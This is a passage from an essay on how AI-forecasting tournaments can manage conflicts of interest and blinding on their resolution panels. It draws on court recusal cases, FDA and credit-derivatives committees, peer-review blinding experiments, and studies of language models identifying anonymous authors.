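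Forecasters and labs can then challenge a panelist, which means asking for the panelist to be removed. In arbitration, the authority in charge of challenges uses the reasonable observer test to decide those that meet the 30-day deadline. Failing to disclose a fact isn't enough to disqualify an arbitrator, because the fact itself must justify the doubt.

For the panel of nine, which votes in January 2031, the timetable could look like this:

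| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2030 | The organiser publishes the forms of the panelists and their alternates, with any waivers |
| December 16 | Last day for challenges |
| December 20 | Challenged panelists reply in writing |
| January 3, 2031 | A separate committee rules on each challenge and gives reasons |
| January 6 | Alternates take the empty seats |
| January 10 | The panel sees the evidence for the first time |
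| January 31 | The panel votes |

Two weeks to challenge a panelist is less time than arbitrators allow, but the organiser has already researched the panelists' possible conflicts and published the findings. A later challenge should succeed only if it rests on a fact that the disclosure forms left out.

### Why panelists shouldn't rule on themselves

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) is the best-known case of a judge who examined his own motives and found nothing improper. In 2002 a West Virginia jury found the coal company Massey liable for fraud and awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million. Before the appeal, the state held elections for the court that would hear it. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin unseat one of the justices, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined.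 Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote.

Caperton asked Benjamin to withdraw, and he refused, saying he had seen "no objective information" that he was biased. In 2007 the court overturned the award by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority.

Both sides then asked other justices to step aside. Justice Maynard, who had been in the majority, did so after photographs showed him on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera while the case was pending. Justice Starcher, a dissenter who had publicly criticised Blankenship's part in the election, also stepped aside and urged Benjamin to do the same. Benjamin stayed and, as acting chief justice, chose the two replacements. Caperton asked him a third time to step aside, citing a poll in which more than 67% of West Virginians doubted that he would be fair. Benjamin refused, and the court ruled for Massey again, three to two. The replacements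 split, so Benjamin's vote was decisive, as it had been the first time.

The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that he should have withdrawn. The majority didn't question his sincerity, but reasoned that judges can misread their own motives and that nobody else can check a judge's private self-examination. The test must therefore be whether an average judge in that position would probably be neutral. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that this test gave judges too little guidance about when to withdraw. He had a point, since the majority relied on how extreme the facts were and named no threshold. A forecasting organiser can avoid this problem by setting its dollar limits in advance.

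When the West Virginia court reheard the case without Benjamin, it ruled for Massey by four votes to one, so Benjamin's conflict may not have changed the result. But nobody could have known that when he cast the deciding vote, and Caperton had good reason not to assume so.

A challenged panelist should neither rule on the challenge nor pick a successor. The other panelists aren't a good choice either, because they may go easy on a colleague who will soon be ruling on them, or a majority may remove a dissenter. A small committee whose members never vote on forecast questions would be better, perhaps a retired judge, a journal editor and a statistician. In the *Devas* arbitration, the president of the International Court of Justice, who was not on the panel, filled this role.

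### Challenges as a weapon

A party can use a challenge to remove a judge who has no conflict but whom it doesn't want on the panel. The 2014 edition of the IBA guidelines warned that parties could use challenges to delay a case or to deny their opponents' choice of arbitrator. If a panel of nine leans five to four towards no, a lab that gets two of the five removed without replacement changes the verdict to yes, four to three.

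The timetable's deadline for challenges falls before the panel has seen any evidence, so a challenger can't hold back an objection until a panelist starts to sound sceptical. The challenger should also have to name a specific tie or statement and give a source for it, rather than just claim that the panelist is "known to be hostile to the company".

Challengers should also disclose their stakes, including any prediction-market contracts. The organiser should draw the order of the alternates at random before challenges open, so that nobody can remove a panelist in order to seat a particular successor. The organiser should also publish every challenge with the committee's reasons, so that readers can see if a lab has objected to six sceptics and no enthusiasts, which would suggest it was trying to choose its own judges. A fee would deter frivolous challenges too, but it would mostly deter individual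 forecasters, since an AI company could easily afford it.

The committee also must not remove panelists just to avoid an argument. If disclosing a tie were enough to disqualify someone, the most candid panelists would be the easiest to remove.

### When almost everyone qualified has a tie

Strict recusal rules depend on someone else being able to do the job. AIS tells reviewers and editors to step aside "wherever possible", but accepts that in a small field the person with special expertise may also have the conflict. Frontier AI is small enough for the same problem to arise.

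Under a long-standing legal principle called the rule of necessity, a judge with a conflict may hear a case if every available judge has one, because otherwise nobody could hear it. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over laws that had cancelled their pay rises. Every federal judge had a financial interest in the outcome, including the nine Supreme Court justices. The justices decided the case anyway, ruling for the judges on two of the four years in dispute and against them on the other two.

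Panels can easily plead necessity too early, though, while replacements without the conflict are still available. In 1925 all three justices of the Texas Supreme Court belonged to the Woodmen of the World, a fraternal insurance society that was a party to a case before them. Governor Pat Neff appointed three women lawyers to hear it instead, since the society didn't admit women and none of them could be members. They ruled for the Woodmen.

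A forecasting organiser is nearly always in Neff's position. It can appoint anyone it likes, and it can annul a question, which a court can't do with a lawsuit. Before it relies on necessity to keep a conflicted panelist, it should publish how many people without ties it asked and why they declined. It also has several other options.

The simplest option is to recuse a panelist only from the questions on which they have a conflict. In a tournament of 20 questions, a former employee of the lab making the claim may have a conflict on three and still be a good judge of the other 17. Any question whose verdict would affect how people see the lab's claim should count as a conflict.

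Organisers need to recruit alternates early, because some untied experts will form ties over time. At the 15% yearly rate of new ties assumed earlier, an organiser who starts with nine untied experts has only a 55% chance of having at least five left after four years. Starting with 14 raises the chance to 93%. Alternates have to file the same forms and obey the same trading ban as panelists, which is a lot to ask of someone who may never vote, so the organiser should probably pay them.

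Experts with a conflict of interest can also advise without voting. An employee of the lab making the claim could explain in writing how the system works, answer the panel's questions in a recorded session, and leave before the discussion begins.

An organiser who wants partisans as full panel members can appoint equal numbers from each side so that their votes cancel out. Alternatively, the organiser can appoint only generalists, such as retired judges or scientists from other fields, who hear experts from both sides as a court would.

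### How often each panel would wrongly say yes

To compare these options, suppose the true answer is no, panelists vote independently, and the majority wins. Each expert without a conflict of interest has a 25% chance of wrongly voting yes. An expert whose conflict favors the claiming lab always votes yes.

If *n* panelists each err independently with probability *e*, the chance that exactly *k* of them err is C(*n*,*k*) × *e*^*k* × (1 − *e*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

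Suppose a nine-member panel has three members who will vote yes regardless and six experts with no conflict of interest. A yes verdict takes five votes, so it needs only two from the six experts. If the correct answer is no, the verdict will be wrong if two or more of them err.

- Chance that none errs: 0.75^6 = 0.178
- Chance that exactly one errs: 6 × 0.25 × 0.75^5 = 0.356
- Chance that two or more err: 1 − 0.178 − 0.356 = 0.466, or about 47%

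Now suppose the three experts with conflicts step aside and only five of the others serve, so that the vote cannot tie. The panel can then reach a wrong yes only if at least three of the five make an error.

- Exactly three err: 10 × 0.25^3 × 0.75^2 = 0.088
- Exactly four err: 5 × 0.25^4 × 0.75 = 0.015
- All five err: 0.25^5 = 0.001
- Total: 0.104, or about 10%

Adding two fixed yes votes and two fixed no votes to these five doesn't change the number of errors needed for a yes verdict. A yes verdict now requires five of nine votes and already has two, so it still takes three errors among the five.

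Seven outsiders who are each right 65% of the time give a wrong yes when at least four of them err. The chances of exactly four, five, six and seven errors are 0.144, 0.047, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 20%.

| Panel | Wrong yes when the truth is no | Wrong no when the truth is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed yes votes, six untied experts | 47% | 0.5% |
| The original nine: three fixed yes votes, two fixed no votes, four untied experts | 26% | 5% |
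| Seven outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Five untied experts | 10% | 10% |
| Five untied experts, two fixed yes votes, two fixed no votes | 10% | 10% |
| Nine untied experts | 5% | 5% |

The panel with three fixed yes votes almost never misses a real milestone, but a panel that always said yes would never miss one either. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the panel with three fixed votes is wrong about 24% of the time overall. Even the outsiders do slightly better than that. They would have to be right about 72% of the time to match the five experts, which a good briefing might achieve.

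The balanced panel works only if the partisans on both sides are equally stubborn. Otherwise, the side with the fairer partisans is at a disadvantage. If the two panelists expected to vote no are instead open-minded and right 75% of the time, the chance of a wrong yes rises from 10% to 24%.

Advisers can't vote, but they influence the panelists who do. If hearing the claiming lab's expert cuts each of the five panelists' chance of error from 25% to 15%, the panel's chance of a wrong yes falls to 3%. If the expert is persuasive but misleading and raises each panelist's chance of error to 35%, the panel's chance of a wrong yes rises to 24%. An organiser can't know in advance which will happen, so a critic with comparable knowledge should be allowed to answer every presentation by the lab.

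The weakest assumption is again that panelists err independently, since one misleading demonstration can fool many of them at once. Suppose this happens in one case out of five, and each untied expert has a 65% chance of error in those cases and a 15% chance in the rest. The average is still 25%. Outsiders' chances of error are ten percentage points higher in both kinds of case.

| Panel | Independent errors | Shared errors |
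|---|---|---|
| Three fixed yes votes, six untied experts | 47% | 37% |
| Seven outsiders | 20% | 24% |
| Five untied experts | 10% | 17% |
| Nine untied experts | 5% | 17% |

Four extra experts halve the risk when errors are independent but don't help when errors are shared. Shared errors also narrow the gap between the conflicted panel and the clean ones. If all the experts without conflicts always vote alike, the three fixed yes votes make no difference, because the other six experts outvote them whenever the six are right. Both expert panels then give a wrong yes 25% of the time, and the outsiders 35%. So removing conflicted panelists helps most when the remaining experts judge independently. Where they all depend on one demonstration, the organiser would do better to pay for a second test.

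### What votes on drugs show about real conflicts

Experts who always vote one way are a worst case. The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide some evidence of how far real experts lean. These committees, made up largely of outside doctors and scientists, vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Many members have worked for drug companies. The FDA discloses their ties and can grant waivers.

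*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida, Stine and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Overall, 28% of voters disclosed one, yet only 1% of committee members were recused. The researchers found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and how people voted. Excluding everyone with a conflict wouldn't have changed the majority's answer at any of the meetings.

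That is reassuring about the committees' answers, but less so about individual members, whose bias is unlikely to change the result of a lopsided vote. Forecast panels exist to decide close cases, where one member's bias could change the result. The study also grouped together ties that may bias members in different directions.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared committee members by type of financial tie, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members with interests in both that company and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference well within chance. The difference was largest for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone,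 who had 4.97 times the odds.

If a panel member without ties has an even chance of voting for a drug, a member with 1.49 times the odds has a 60% chance, and one with 4.97 times the odds has an 83% chance.

The study doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because companies may prefer to hire doctors who already like their drugs. This distinction hardly matters when choosing a panel, since the vote is predictable either way. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because a panelist who believed in the product before being paid will still believe in it after giving the money back.

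Ties to several companies may cancel out, because a competitor usually gains if the committee rejects the drug. Such ties may also just be a sign that a panelist is good and therefore in demand. On AI questions, ties cancel out only when the labs want different answers. A consultant to three labs has fairly balanced interests if the question is whether one of them reached a milestone first. But if the question is whether *any* lab has built a system as good as the best researchers, all three clients might want the answer to be yes.

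The FDA figures can make the panel calculation more realistic. Suppose the three conflicted experts know as much as the others but have 1.49 times the odds of voting yes. When the truth is no, each has about a 33% chance of wrongly voting yes, instead of 25%. A panel of these three and six experts without conflicts gives a wrong yes only 7% of the time, compared with 10% for five experts without conflicts, so recusal would make the verdict less accurate. If the conflicted experts instead have 4.97 times the odds of voting yes, each one's chance of a wrong vote is 62%, and the panel's chance of a wrong yes rises to 20%. Recusal improves accuracy once each conflicted expert's chance of a wrong vote exceeds about 42%.

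The odds from drug committees apply only roughly to AI panels, and outsiders may distrust a verdict that is in theory more accurate. But they suggest being strict about people who work for or advise only the lab making the claim, and more relaxed about small or widely spread ties, especially when experts without ties are scarce.

### Firms that rule on their own contracts

The committees that rule on credit default swaps have let experts with conflicts of interest vote since 2009. A credit default swap is similar to insurance on a debt. The seller pays the buyer if a company or government suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy. People can sometimes dispute whether one has happened, and five regional Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees decide for everyone who trades on standard terms. Their members are mostly banks and investment funds, which may hold swaps whose payout depends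 on the ruling.

The rules practically guarantee this. Banks qualify mainly by how much they trade, according to *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review that ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, commissioned from the law firm Linklaters. A fund can qualify by having $1 billion of swaps on a single borrower. Each committee has room for ten dealers and five other firms, but in April 2024 most had nine dealers and three others.

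Members can't recuse themselves over a conflict. Every voting firm has to vote in a binding vote unless it or an affiliate is the borrower in question.

The main safeguard is that the most important decisions need 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15 on a full committee. ISDA (2012) presented this as protection against either the buyers or the sellers of swaps. If neither answer gets 80%, three independent reviewers hear arguments from both sides and decide. Reviewers had decided four cases by 2024. Unlike committee members, they may step aside over a conflict of interest.

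On the panel with three fixed yes votes, an 80% rule would require eight votes out of nine. A wrong yes would then need at least five errors among the six untied experts, which happens less than 0.5% of the time. No could never win outright, since at most six people would vote for it, so the question would go to the reviewers more than 99% of the time. If each of the three reviewers is right 75% of the time, the overall chance of a wrong yes is about 16%, down from 47%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the supermajority rule sending the decision to people without conflicts.

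When the committees were new, the main safeguards against conflicts of interest were the supermajority requirement and public votes. GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?* quoted a spokesman as saying that ISDA had no explicit language on conflicts. The legal scholar Dan Awrey later warned that dealers might "vote their book", meaning vote for whatever helped their trading positions, or trade favours across rulings. From January 2016, members had to promise that they had policies for managing conflicts. Most members now send lawyers rather than traders.

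The 2024 review found these policies weak. The rules allow the lawyer who casts the vote to know how much the firm stands to gain, and allow traders to lobby that lawyer about the answer. Some firms chose to be stricter, but outsiders could not check. One regulator pointed out that the banks that manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, also had conflict policies.

There are also reasonable arguments in the committees' defence. They answered 142 questions in five years, 57% of them within 30 days, and most decisions are unanimous. Interviewees broadly thought the answers were right, though nine of them were committee members. A firm that twists a definition may also be hurt by the precedent later. This deterrent is weaker for AI panels, because a panelist may judge one big milestone and never face a similar question again.

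Unanimous votes are hard to interpret here. Several people told the reviewers that members were reluctant to cast minority votes because other firms had accused past dissenters of voting for their own profit. A conflict of interest can therefore also distort the votes of honest members, who may avoid dissenting so that they don't look corrupt.

The review recommended allowing recusals, adding up to three independent members (such as retired judges), and letting a simple majority send hard questions to an independent panel. Some people worried that the independent members would be "bamboozled" by specialists, and others that the specialists would defer to them too much. The regulators interviewed wanted to go further and send almost every important question to an independent panel. Linklaters preferred to start small and see how well it worked. It also suggested that three independent members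 voting together could block a ruling. That is true on a committee of 14 but not on one of 15, where the other 12 votes are exactly the 80% needed for a ruling.

Reform has been slow. Market participants broadly supported independent members and a separate body to oversee the rules, according to consultation results published in September 2024 (ISDA, 2024). They rejected independent audits of members' compliance procedures, according to the law firm Ashurst. *Strengthening DC Governance* (O'Malia, 2025) reports that the committees voted to create the oversight body in July 2025. The body's February 2026 agenda included sending questions to the outside reviewers faster, but only as a discussion item (CDS Governance Committee, *Agenda for February 2026 Meeting*, 2026).

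ISDA's Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees normally consider a question only if at least one voting member agrees to, so firms can block a question they dislike if none of them takes it up. Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a draft from March, would make the committees accept many questions about widely traded borrowers automatically. A forecast panel needs the same safeguard, because panelists who can decline a question, or call it too vague to resolve, can protect a lab without ever voting for it.

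In June 2026, ISDA (2026) announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence would administer the committees. It said that a move to a decision-making body of people outside the market had been agreed but had not yet happened. The oversight body responsible for this change includes eight banks and five investment firms, according to a July list from the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026). Seventeen years after the committees began, the firms with positions still have most of the control over how they will be replaced. A forecasting organiser can avoid this by settling its recusal rules before it appoints anyone.

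## Hiding who made the forecast and who appointed the judge

Recusal deals with ties that a panelist can declare on a form, but the panelists who stay may still admire a famous forecaster, dislike a lab or feel grateful to whoever appointed them. An organiser can often withhold the names that would prompt these feelings.

### What to hide for each task

A panel deciding whether an event happened needs only the question, the resolution criteria and the evidence. The organiser can therefore withhold every forecast, the average forecast and any prediction market price. This blinding does almost no harm, because the panelists lose no information they ought to use.

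A panel estimating a quantity can also work without seeing the forecasts, and it can choose its method before it sees the data. The AI Futures Project's figure for the pace of AI progress in 2025, for example, depended on how the group averaged. If the graders had first chosen a formula using made-up figures, nobody could have suspected them of picking it for the answer it gave.

A panel rating forecasters' reasoning has to read the text, but it doesn't need to know who wrote it.

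Capability questions are harder to blind. Everyone on the panel of nine knows which lab is claiming the milestone, so removing its name from a report wouldn't hide it. The organiser can still hide the source of each report. It could set ten research problems and collect three reports on each, one from the claimed system, one from a rival's system and one from an experienced human researcher. The panelists would then grade the 30 reports without labels. If they rated the system's reports as highly as the humans', their opinion of the lab could hardly explain the result. Paying good researchers to write ten reports would be expensive, though, and the format wouldn't work for a project that takes a year.

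| Task | What panelists see | What the organiser withholds | What may still give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an event happened | Question, criteria, evidence | All forecasts and market prices | Forecasts the panelists have already read |
| Estimate a quantity | Made-up data first, then the real data | Forecasts, and the real data until the method is fixed | Estimates that others have published |
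| Rate reasoning | The text of each argument | Author, employer, links to the author's other work | Favourite arguments, famous scenarios |
| Judge a capability | Unlabelled work from several systems and people | Names of labs, models and people | A model's habits of style, published scores |

Blinding doesn't replace recusal. An engineer who helped build a system will probably recognise its work whatever the organiser deletes.

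### A blinding protocol

For a panel that rates arguments or grades outputs, the procedure could run like this:

1. The organiser appoints a clerk who has no stake in the answer, never votes and stays out of the discussion. The clerk gives each text a random code and keeps the only list that matches codes to names.
2. The clerk compares the authors with the colleagues on each panelist's disclosure form, and doesn't give panelists texts by people they know well.
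3. The clerk removes names, employers, links, file data and phrases such as "as I argued in my 2028 paper". A second person checks the result.
4. Each panelist receives the texts in a different random order, so that no author always benefits from coming first or suffers from coming last.
5. Panelists score the texts alone and send their sealed scores to the clerk, with brief reasons.
6. Each panelist guesses who wrote each text, choosing from a list of names, and notes what gave it away.
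7. The panel discusses the texts by code and votes again. The clerk keeps both sets of votes.
8. The clerk reveals the names. Any panelist who now wants to change a vote has to explain why in writing.

The second step is awkward because the clerk can't ask panelists about a conflict with an author without hinting that the author wrote one of the forecasts. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) describes a solution from PLDI, a programming languages conference. The chair sent each reviewer a list that mixed possibly conflicted authors with randomly chosen ones, and asked the reviewer to mark the conflicts.

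Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, score an application before they read one another's comments, according to Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*. They may revise the score later, but their first score stays on record.

Organisers disagree about when to reveal authors' names. Of the three computing conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, one told reviewers the names as soon as they submitted a first review, another did so before the committee met, and PLDI revealed names only for accepted papers, after all the decisions. The chairs of the first conference said knowing the authors helped them understand a paper's value in a couple of cases. PLDI's chair allowed for such cases by revealing names on request, which was very rarely necessary.

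A forecast panel should probably follow PLDI and count the vote taken before judges learn the forecasters' names. An exception makes sense when a name is evidence, for example because a lab has a history of training its models on test questions. The organiser should announce any exception beforehand, since it would otherwise be an easy excuse for rewarding a favourite.

The blinding procedure should also be public. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviews 52 trials, 18 of which relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported that the assessors were blind to patients' treatment, but five didn't report how they maintained the blinding.

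### Checking the guesses against chance

The clerk can check whether the blinding worked by comparing the guesses in step 6 with what chance would produce. If nine panelists each read ten arguments and pick the author of each from five names, random guessing will give 18 correct answers out of 90 on average. It will give 26 or more only about 3% of the time, so a panel that gets 40 right is identifying authors despite the redaction.

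One masked system gives much weaker evidence. If nine panelists each guess which of three labs built it, six or more will be right by luck about 4% of the time, so six correct guesses would be a reasonable threshold for suspecting that the masking failed. But if each panelist actually has a 50% chance of naming the right lab, the panel will reach that threshold only about a quarter of the time.

In the NIH experiment, reviewers who read applications without names guessed the race of White applicants correctly 87% of the time, but they also guessed that 61% of Black applicants were White. Most were simply guessing the more common answer, so the 87% alone doesn't show that redaction failed. Similarly, a panelist who answers "OpenAI" every time will usually be right if OpenAI built most of the systems, so the clerk should include similar numbers of systems from each lab.

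Wrong guesses matter too. PLDI accepted 7% of the papers whose authors nobody tried to guess, 22% of those with at least one correct guess and 25% of those where every guess was wrong. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers may associate work they admire with well-known researchers. A panelist could assume an impressive report came from a leading lab and then score it higher for that reason. The clerk should therefore compare scores by the name each panelist guessed, whether or not the guess was right.

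### How much a name changes a review

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest measurement of how an author's name affects reviewers. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Both men also helped run the experiment. The main comparison covered 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named neither man and then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

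| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also improved the reviewers' answers about whether the data supported the conclusions, although the data and the conclusions were the same.

A reviewer could defend some of this on the grounds that an author's record is evidence of whether the steps in a paper that are hard to check are sound. That defence is weaker on a forecast panel because the tournament already scores each forecaster's record, so a panel that rates an argument more highly because of the record counts the record twice.

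Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran a larger experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each of 500 papers to four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't, although a few papers received only three reviews. They tested whether seeing the names changed the odds of a favourable review, after allowing for how good the blinded reviewers thought the paper was.

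| Who wrote the paper | Change in the odds | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A famous author | × 1.63 | 62% |
| Someone at a top university | × 1.58 | 61% |
| Someone at a top company | × 2.10 | 68% |

The last row is the most relevant to AI panels, because the "top companies" were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. Tomkins and Heavlin worked at Google, so their advice to hide the names went against their employer's apparent interest.

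The numbers are less certain than they look, though. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that, under plausible conditions, the statistical test behind them can find bias where none exists. This can happen when blinded reviewers measure quality imprecisely and famous authors do write better papers. Fame then predicts some of the quality that the blinded scores missed, so an unbiased reviewer appears to favour famous authors. Blinded reviewers at the conference did agree rather poorly, with a correlation of 0.38 between their scores. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same manuscript throughout, but they tested only one pair of names, with an extreme difference in fame.

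Seeing authors' names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to read. Reviewers who could see the names volunteered for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who couldn't, and tended to choose papers from top universities and companies. An organiser can prevent this by assigning texts to panelists instead of letting them choose.

### How often reviewers see through it

At the three conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess about the authors. Reviewers who did guess were right 72% to 85% of the time. Experts guessed more often than others but weren't clearly more accurate. The chairs heard several times from people who had been sure a colleague had written a paper and then learned they were wrong.

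These rates are less reassuring for a panel of nine. If each panelist independently had the same chance as one of those reviewers of recognising an author, at least one would succeed for between 60% and 93% of the texts. The true figure would be lower, because some texts are much easier to recognise than others. At PLDI, 40% of the guesses were about just 13% of the papers. Still, one panelist who recognises an author can tell the other eight, which is another reason to collect scores before the panel discusses the texts.

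The NIH experiment gives the best idea of how long redaction takes. A team of 25 people removed names and institutions from 1,200 real grant applications, spending two to eight hours on each and another two to four hours checking it. Reviewers still correctly named the applicant or research group in 21.6% of the redacted reviews. Leaving those reviews out hardly changed the results, so a few correct guesses don't seem to ruin blinded review. At the same rate, a clerk would need 120 to 360 hours to redact and check 30 long research reports. A one-page argument should take far less time.

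Redaction roughly halved the gap between White and Black applicants' scores, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations among applications matched for quality and other features. The gap narrowed because White applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' stayed the same. However, the main planned test of whether redaction affected the two groups differently wasn't statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that White applicants lost an unfair advantage. Another is that they had built more of their case on their own records, so redaction left gaps in it. A forecasting organiser can avoid such gaps by telling forecasters in advance that panelists won't know who they are, so that they write arguments that don't depend on their identity.

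### Why the clinical evidence seems to conflict

In many clinical trials, an assessor decides whether each patient has recovered, and may or may not know who received the treatment. Researchers have used such trials to test whether knowing this affects the assessor's judgment, and their results appear to conflict.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. They compared odds ratios, here the odds of failure among treated patients divided by the odds among the other patients. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. The unblinded assessors' ratios were on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' ratios, which exaggerated the treatment's effect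 by 36%.

In a typical trial, changing the unblinded verdict on only about 3% of the patients would have removed this difference. In an invented trial with 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, a blinded assessor counts 40 of the treated patients and 50 of the untreated ones as failures. The odds ratio is (40/60) ÷ (50/50), or 0.67. If an unblinded assessor counts six of the 40 treated failures as successes, changing the verdict on 3% of all the patients, the ratio falls by 23% to (34/66) ÷ (50/50), or 0.52.

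*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, found that blinding had no average effect on those estimates. It covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which combines trials that address the same medical question, and compared blinded with unblinded trials within each meta-analysis. For subjective outcomes judged by an observer, the ratio between the two groups' estimates was 1.01, where 1 means no difference.

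Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgments of the same outcome in the same trial, so little except the blinding could explain a difference. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may also have differed in their patients, doses and standards of care. If the unblinded trials happened to enrol patients who responded less well to treatment, that could hide a bias in the assessments. But research teams probably pay for a second, blinded assessor mainly when they expect bias, so Hróbjartsson's 21 trials may be more biased than average.

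The two studies' plausible ranges also overlap. The first ran from 0.43 to 0.96 and the second from 0.86 to 1.18. A true average of 0.9, or a 10% exaggeration, would fit both. It would also fit the pooled estimate of 0.86, with a range of 0.81 to 0.92, that *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reached by combining comparisons within 83 trials. A modest average bias that is much larger in some trials seems the most likely explanation.

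AI panels more closely resemble the trials with two assessors. An organiser wants to know what the same people would have decided on the same evidence without seeing the name, and those trials come close to measuring that. The panels' verdicts also depend on judgment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated effects on both subjective rating scales and the timing of events, and forecast panels must produce both ratings and dates.

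A trial, however, adds up hundreds of judgments, so a slight bias shows in the total. When nine judges vote on one question, the same bias usually won't change the result unless the question is close. MetaBLIND recommends that trials keep blinding until someone repeats the study. For a forecast panel, withholding the forecasts is worth doing even if the benefit is tiny, because it takes no extra work. Spending hundreds of hours on redaction is harder to justify for an easy question.

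### When a model can name the author

Panelists can tell who wrote some forecasts no matter what the clerk deletes. Most people who follow AI would recognise a scenario about a company called OpenBrain as *AI 2027*, and a prediction of human-level AI in 2029 will make many panelists think of Ray Kurzweil.

Language models can now recognise much less famous people. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and asked which of five researchers in the field had written it. The papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The better model chose correctly 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 graduate researchers.

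The human figure is strange, because random guessing would give 20%. Perhaps the researchers were drawn to better-known names. It is fairer to compare the model with chance, and its accuracy was about twice that. The model was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that was already old when the study appeared, and it had only an abstract to work from. A current model with a full argument and a public list of the tournament's entrants would probably do better.

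In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent with web search to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, but the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers warn that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than most. The agent also identified an estimated nine of the 33 scientists it tried to identify from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published about their use of AI.

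Both studies suggest that having a model rewrite every argument in the same plain style would help only a little, though nobody seems to have tested this directly on forecasts. Gloire and Mitra's model kept the true author on its shortlist 84% of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields, compared with 52% to 62% when they worked on similar topics. The model evidently relied heavily on subject matter, which rewriting leaves in place. Lermen and colleagues' agent worked from a summary of facts about the user that another model had drawn from the original posts, so much of the user's own style was already gone.

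Rewriting can also damage the argument the panel is supposed to rate. For example, a forecaster might write, "I'm at 35%, because the last three jumps came from training runs that nobody can afford to repeat before 2030. If the next run slips, I'd go to 20%." A model might rewrite this as "The forecaster considers the milestone unlikely because of rising costs." This loses the reason for the number and the event that would change it, which are the best parts of the argument. A more careful rewrite would keep them, but they are also the parts most likely to identify the author.

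An organiser can test this trade-off before the tournament by taking 40 old arguments by known authors, preparing a redacted and a rewritten version of each, and asking a strong model to pick each one's author from five names. Guessing would get eight right on average. If the model identifies 22 authors from the redacted versions and 19 from the rewritten ones, rewriting hides too little extra to be worth doing. If it identifies only ten from the rewritten ones, the organiser should have one group of readers rate the redacted versions and another rate the rewritten ones, and adopt rewriting only if both groups rank the arguments in much the same order.

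A template is probably better. Forecasters could answer the same four questions: what usually happens in similar cases, what their main evidence is, what the best argument against their forecast is, and what would change their mind. That makes the texts look more alike without anyone altering the content.

Panelists should also promise not to search for the texts online or paste them into an AI model. The organiser can't fully enforce this, but most panelists have little reason to break it unless they are looking for a friend or a rival. Those who recognise an author by accident should privately tell the clerk, who can record it and leave out their score for that text.

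### Where to store the names

Blinding can fail even when every document is properly redacted, because the list of names can leak. On November 27, 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, learned of a bug in OpenReview, its peer-review website. The bug exposed the names of authors, reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and circulated them. According to ICLR, a commenter then publicly identified reviewers on 600 papers, and outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

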